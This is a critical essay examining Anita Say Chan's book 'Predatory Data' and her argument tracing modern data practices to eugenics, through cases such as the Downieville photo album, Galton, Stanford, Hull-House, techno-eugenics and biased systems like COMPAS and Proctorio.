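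The article is also much friendlier to industry than the Manifest-No, which attacked "phony 'ethics'" and the half-measures of big technology companies. The article had thirteen authors, so its tone doesn't show that Chan had softened her views. The Manifest-No had also committed its authors to entering "ethically compromised spaces like the academy and industry" to change them.

### Can small projects make a difference?

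Flock's cameras were reading about a billion licence plates a month in 1,400 American cities when Balasubramaniam and colleagues wrote their guide. The researchers had classified 54 police records by hand. A sceptic might reasonably doubt that such small-scale work can do much about systems as large as Flock's.

When Kerby asked Chan in 2020 how she approached scale, she preferred to talk about connection. People who mine battery materials, for instance, know that their work supports Silicon Valley, even if its customers don't. She wanted researchers to build alliances between such places, such as Urbana-Champaign and Puno in Peru. She also argued that Silicon Valley is "a province" whose products often fail where its local assumptions don't hold. In her view, local knowledge is a strength because it keeps researchers accountable to the people around them.

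The Manifest-No is blunter, rejecting any suggestion that reforms like its own are "too slow, too expensive" or too small to matter. This shows resolve but doesn't answer sceptics.

Chan's reply is persuasive for some tasks. Testing the police's claim required 54 records, and a far larger dataset would not have helped. A directory of services in Champaign County only has to cover that county. But the reply is weaker when the harm comes from the size of the network. Urbana could decline to buy cameras, but its residents would still pass them when they drive into Champaign. The guide also lists 18 outside organisations with access to the data, including a police department in Virginia. Limiting that kind of sharing would probably require state law or joint action by many towns. Chan's alliances might help achieve this, but they would need far more money and staff than a lab that relied heavily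 on grants and graduate students.

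## What does Predatory Data argue, and how well does the argument hold?

In *Predatory Data*, Chan argues that the technology industry continues practices begun by eugenicists, who gathered data on immigrants and poor people to rank them and used the rankings to justify exclusion. She thinks companies now do much the same with far more data. The University of California Press advertises the book as the first to draw a "direct line" from past eugenicists to big data.

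Chan defines predatory data broadly, as roughly the systematic abuse of data collection to entrench power. This wording is translated back into English from a Russian review, *Digital Eugenics under the Guise of Neutral Data* (Belyaev, 2026), which quotes the definition from page 10 of the book. A company could abuse data collection in this way without drawing on eugenics, so the historical link needs separate evidence.

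That link could be direct descent, in which eugenicists passed down a method, a law or an organisation to the people who collect data today. It could be institutional, if the same universities or agencies housed both groups. Or it could be a resemblance, which may be a useful warning but can arise without any historical connection. A "direct line" means descent, which only some of Chan's examples support.

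### The Downieville album

Around the turn of the twentieth century, John T. Mason, a justice of the peace in the old mining town of Downieville, California, kept an album with 176 identification photographs of Sierra County's Chinese residents. The notes beside the photographs included each person's name, job, age, height and physical features, according to the Online Archive of California's *Photograph Album of Chinese Men and Women in Sierra County, 1890-1930*. Some entries gained later notes about deaths, relatives or a return to China. Hyperallergic's *The Photos Left Behind From the Chinese Exclusion Era* reports that the entry for Ung Gook, a 55-year-old housekeeper, ends with "Gone to China for good 1900".

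According to Belyaev, Chan presents the album as a forerunner of modern databases of unwanted people. Publishers Weekly's *Predatory Data* (2024), an early review, attributes two larger claims to her: that Downieville's Chinese residents were the first population monitored through data collection, and that they were surveilled from 1890 to 1930 because eugenicists in charge of public policy thought the community had "hereditary vices".

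The claim to be first can't be right as stated, because the United States had held a census since 1790 and other governments had counted their subjects long before that. Chan's own evidence also contradicts a narrower claim about photographs. In an article for Political Research Associates' *The Public Eye* (2025), she wrote that the US government began to demand photographs from Chinese women under the Page Act of 1875, a law meant to keep out prostitutes. Belyaev also reports that the book describes the mapping of Chinese districts in San Francisco in the 1850s. Publishers Weekly may have oversimplified a more careful sentence.

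The role of eugenicists is also doubtful. The Geary Act of 1892 required Chinese immigrants to register with the federal government. D. D. Beatty, who took most of the photographs in 1894, was an inspector for the US Bureau of Immigration, according to the California Historical Society's *National Library Week* (2017). Hyperallergic calls Mason's record-keeping "extrajudicial", and an essay excerpted on the history website Bunk calls him a constable. Mason also used the album for notes on warrants and arrests. It may therefore have been an official register, a policeman's private reference book, or both.

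All this points to immigration control and policing. Anti-Chinese campaigners did talk about heredity, and Chan quotes propaganda that accused Chinese women of polluting the nation's blood. But she would need evidence of what Beatty, Mason or their superiors believed to call the album a product of eugenics.

Today's immigrant databases may also have developed from police work. Bunk's *The Surveillance of Immigrants Remade American Policing* traces police surveillance of immigrants to late nineteenth-century cities, where officials worried about immigrant districts they couldn't see into. In 1895 New York demolished a block of one such district, Mulberry Bend, and replaced it with an open park where it was hard to hide from the police. Immigration officials also measured Chinese people's bodies with the Bertillon system, which the French police had devised to recognise repeat offenders. The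 Downieville album is good evidence that modern surveillance of immigrants has a long history, but most of that history seems to involve exclusion laws and police files.

### From Galton to Stanford

Direct descent is easiest to show in statistics. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also pioneered correlation and regression. Data scientists still rely on these methods, which measure how closely two things vary together and use one to predict the other. Belyaev reports that Chan doesn't think Galton's double role was a coincidence, because early statisticians used such techniques to make social hierarchies look scientific.

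The descent from Galton's methods is real, but it proves less than it seems to, because people who reject everything he wanted to do with those methods also use them. An economist, for example, can use regression to show that a company underpays women.

Chan has much stronger evidence that eugenicists influenced American law. In 1916 Madison Grant published *The Passing of the Great Race*, which warned that immigrants would wipe out a superior white population. The book had statistical tables and coloured maps of ethnic groups, and Belyaev notes that supporters of immigration limits used the maps in Congress. Chan wrote in her *Public Eye* article that 15 states passed laws between 1907 and 1917 permitting the forced sterilisation of groups such as convicted criminals and people with mental illnesses or disabilities. California sterilised about 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979.

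She is less careful about the immigration laws. She wrote that the psychologist Henry Goddard helped to make intelligence tests a requirement under the 1917 Immigration Act, and that the acts of 1917 and 1924 introduced race-based quotas. The 1917 act instead imposed a reading test and barred people from much of Asia. Congress first set quotas by nationality in 1921 and tightened them in 1924. These mistakes don't refute her point that eugenicists helped to restrict immigration, but they matter because her argument traces how some groups influenced others.

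The universities are an example of shared institutions. Publishers Weekly reports that Chan traces how eugenics became a respectable field of study at Harvard, Northwestern and Berkeley. Stanford is even closer to the technology industry. Cockerell (2026) describes in *‘A hotbed of eugenics’* how Stanford became a centre of eugenic thought under its president David Starr Jordan, a prominent eugenicist. Stanford named its zoology building after Jordan in 1917. A statue of Louis Agassiz, who believed that human races were separate species, stood on the building until October 2020.

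Cockerell's account independently supports Chan, but the presence of eugenics and computing on the same campus is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Chan herself wrote that hundreds of American universities taught eugenics, so one could trace almost any profession that recruits graduates, including medicine, law and social work, to a university with a eugenic past. The case would be stronger if particular teachers, courses or donors had carried eugenic ideas into computing.

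Chan made her boldest claim of continuity between eugenics and the present in *The Public Eye*, where she said that the Trump administration's immigration policy "builds from" the eugenicists' playbook. Her examples included CBP Home, a government app that undocumented migrants can use to register to leave the country, and a $30 million contract for the data company Palantir. Palantir was to build a platform combining tax, social security and immigration records to help the immigration agency, ICE, find people to deport.

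Chan compared the app to the Page Act because in both cases migrants are asked to hand over information to prove that they are the "good" kind. The comparison is sharp, and continuity within immigration enforcement is plausible because the federal government has been registering and sorting immigrants ever since. But the Page Act came eight years before Galton named eugenics, and Chan doesn't show that Palantir's methods came from eugenicists. The example supports descent from immigration control, but only a resemblance to eugenics.

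### Smart cities

A "smart city" uses sensors, cameras and software to manage services such as traffic, energy and policing. Publishers Weekly reports that Chan connects smart cities to eugenic design, which sought to create "purified" lifestyles for elites by removing "anomalies".

The comparison with eugenics is most useful where a system singles out one group of residents. The police cameras that Chan's team studied in Champaign may be such a case, since the team found them concentrated in majority-Black neighbourhoods. The comparison is of little use for understanding a sensor that reports a leaking water pipe. For this example to descend from eugenics, planners would have had to take ideas from eugenicists and pass them on. Publishers Weekly names no such planners, so the example seems to show only a resemblance.

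### Intelligence tests and techno-eugenics

Goddard tested immigrants at Ellis Island in 1913. Belyaev notes that the questions made little sense to people new to the country. Goddard concluded that over 80% of the non-Nordic immigrants were "feebleminded". Eugenicists later argued that intelligence was inborn and fixed, so schools and welfare were wasted on people with low scores.

Chan sees something similar in Silicon Valley and calls it "techno-eugenics". Belyaev and Publishers Weekly report that her examples include the investor Peter Thiel's doubts about mass higher education and Elon Musk's hostility to public education. According to Belyaev, she also cites memes about "white genocide" that Musk shared in 2023. She also compares Goddard's tests with the detailed data that charities collect to pick out "deserving" recipients.

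These examples vary a lot in strength. Most people who think too many students go to university have reasons unrelated to genes, such as debt. Charities were separating the deserving poor from the undeserving well before Galton, so that habit doesn't need a eugenic explanation either. The distinctive belief of eugenics was that human worth is inherited and that society should therefore influence who has children.

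Cockerell found people in the industry who come much closer to that belief. Musk has said publicly that he wants "smart people" to have more children. Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, back companies that edit genes or screen embryos, and some firms offer parents predictions of a future child's IQ, height or lifespan. Some founders call their work "liberal eugenics", presumably to separate parents' choices from state coercion.

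This is the best evidence for techno-eugenics, and it appeared nearly two years after the book. The aim of selecting children for intelligence is the same, though the means differ, and some of those involved have adopted the name. But it is evidence about the beliefs and investments of a wealthy group, and it doesn't show that eugenics explains how an online shop or a search engine handles its customers' data.

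### Hull-House and data for reform

About half the book is about people who used data differently, according to *Anita Say Chan, "Predatory Data"*, New Books Network's summary of an interview by the sociologist Laura Stark and her students at Vanderbilt University. Chan's main historical example is Hull-House, a Chicago "settlement" where the reformer Jane Addams and other educated women lived among poor immigrants. In 1895 its residents published *Hull-House Maps and Papers*, which mapped the nationalities and wages of families in the neighbourhood.

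In the resource list for Data & Society's 2025 book talk *Resisting Predatory Data*, Chan describes Hull-House as a "pluralistic space for data solidarity". She says its feminist and immigrant researchers, whom universities wouldn't accept, pushed back against Social Darwinism, the idea that social inequality reflects natural fitness. Belyaev reports that they lived close to their subject and felt answerable to it, and that their findings supported better housing, education and working conditions.

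Yet Hull-House classified immigrants too. Its residents and Madison Grant both published coloured maps of ethnic groups, only 21 years apart. Grant wanted his readers to fear the people on his map, while the Hull-House researchers wanted to show how little the people on theirs earned. If the same technique could serve both purposes, sorting people by nationality isn't eugenic in itself. It matters more who collects the data, what they want it for, and whether the people it describes have any say.

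This supports Chan's view that data work could have developed differently, and in some places did. It also makes her "direct line" harder to defend, because today's data industry could be traced to the social survey as easily as to the eugenic register. The maps could also have done harm despite the good intentions behind them, since anyone who wanted to keep Italians out of Chicago could have used them to find the poorest Italian streets.

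Chan then turns to modern projects, including community data work in Champaign. In Argentina, activists built a national register of feminicides because official records left victims out. Belyaev says they chose not to compete on volume and speed, and worked slowly to add missing women to the state's figures. They still had to classify deaths as feminicide or not, but they did so on behalf of the people classified. Chan calls the coexistence of many such methods "data pluralism".

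### How reviewers received it

Belyaev, a philosopher at a university in Lipetsk, wrote what seems to be the only scholarly review of the book so far, in the *Russian Sociological Review*. He liked the book a good deal. He praised its range and sources, and thought nobody had previously connected scientific racism with big data in such detail.

He complained that Chan jumps between periods so quickly that the connection isn't always clear, and that she concentrates on English-speaking countries. He would have liked to read about predatory data under undemocratic governments. He also expected some critics to object that she stretches "eugenics" to cover everything from biometric surveillance to billionaires' antisocial remarks.

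Belyaev defended her on that last point because he thought all her cases shared the core of the eugenic project, a drive to strengthen the "best" at the expense of people treated as surplus. But that description would also fit a ruthless employer or an exclusive school. If eugenics doesn't have to involve heredity or reproduction, the term applies to so many things that it explains much less.

The other praise is of limited use in judging the argument. Publishers Weekly called the book "illuminating and unsettling" but mostly summarised it. A Midwest Book Review notice, quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, repeats the publisher's own description almost word for word. The endorsements on the open-access page for *Predatory Data* come from established scholars such as Nick Couldry and Mary L. Gray, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books. The same page confirms that the book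 went through peer review.

### Is AI neutral?

According to the New Books Network summary, Chan thinks the trouble with AI starts before anyone uses it, because companies train it on data gathered through practices that devalue immigrants, women and poor people. She therefore rejects the common view that AI is neither good nor bad and that everything depends on how we use it.

In *An Excerpt from Predatory Data*, Chan adds an argument that doesn't depend on history. Many AI systems work by prediction and tend to favour whatever is most common in their data. She fears that this will reproduce majority views and make it harder to see unusual ways of living, which she calls "improbable worlds" and wants people to defend. Musicians and other artists, for example, may feel pressure to cater to tastes that a platform has already measured.

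Chan gives two examples of systems that failed particular groups. COMPAS, a program that judges in several US states have used to estimate whether someone will reoffend, overpredicted future crime by Black people and underpredicted it by white people. At her university, the exam-monitoring software Proctorio too often flagged students of colour and students with visual impairments as possible cheats.

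Both examples support her claim that a system can treat people unfairly even when its user means well, but they don't show that eugenics was the cause. Proctorio's facial recognition could fail some students because its makers hadn't tested it on enough different faces. The fix might then be fairly ordinary, such as testing the product better or no longer using it.

Her point about probability is plausible but too general. Developers can adjust a language model after its initial training, and users can ask it for a minority view or an obscure musical style, so it needn't always return the most common answer. Researchers can measure how far AI narrows culture in practice, but the excerpt relies on complaints from artists. Her claim that designers make choices about people before a product reaches anyone is stronger. It is enough to reject the idea that AI is neutral, but it doesn't show that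 every use of AI is harmful.

### Superintelligence and extinction

On 10 April 2025, Chan discussed the book at an online Data & Society event with Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction. Maia Woluchem moderated. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that they regard as overlapping and partly rooted in eugenics: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

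The three speakers made different points in the remarks that Data & Society published. Torres said that techno-eugenics was an existential threat, more likely and more serious than an asteroid strike. Gebru complained that people now ask what a superintelligent machine will do, when they should ask about the people who are amassing power, exploiting the environment and stealing data. Chan said that people already have the tools for different conversations about data and technology, and urged the audience to "build other forms of solidarity".

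Chan doesn't appear to have written or spoken directly about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, or about whether AI could cause human extinction. In the book excerpt, she criticises "inflated cries of existential crisis" alongside "xenophobic paranoia", and describes both as old strategies for justifying authoritarian rule and keeping majority populations dominant. She is criticising people who warn of social or technological decline, and we can't infer from this whether she thinks advanced AI could escape human control.
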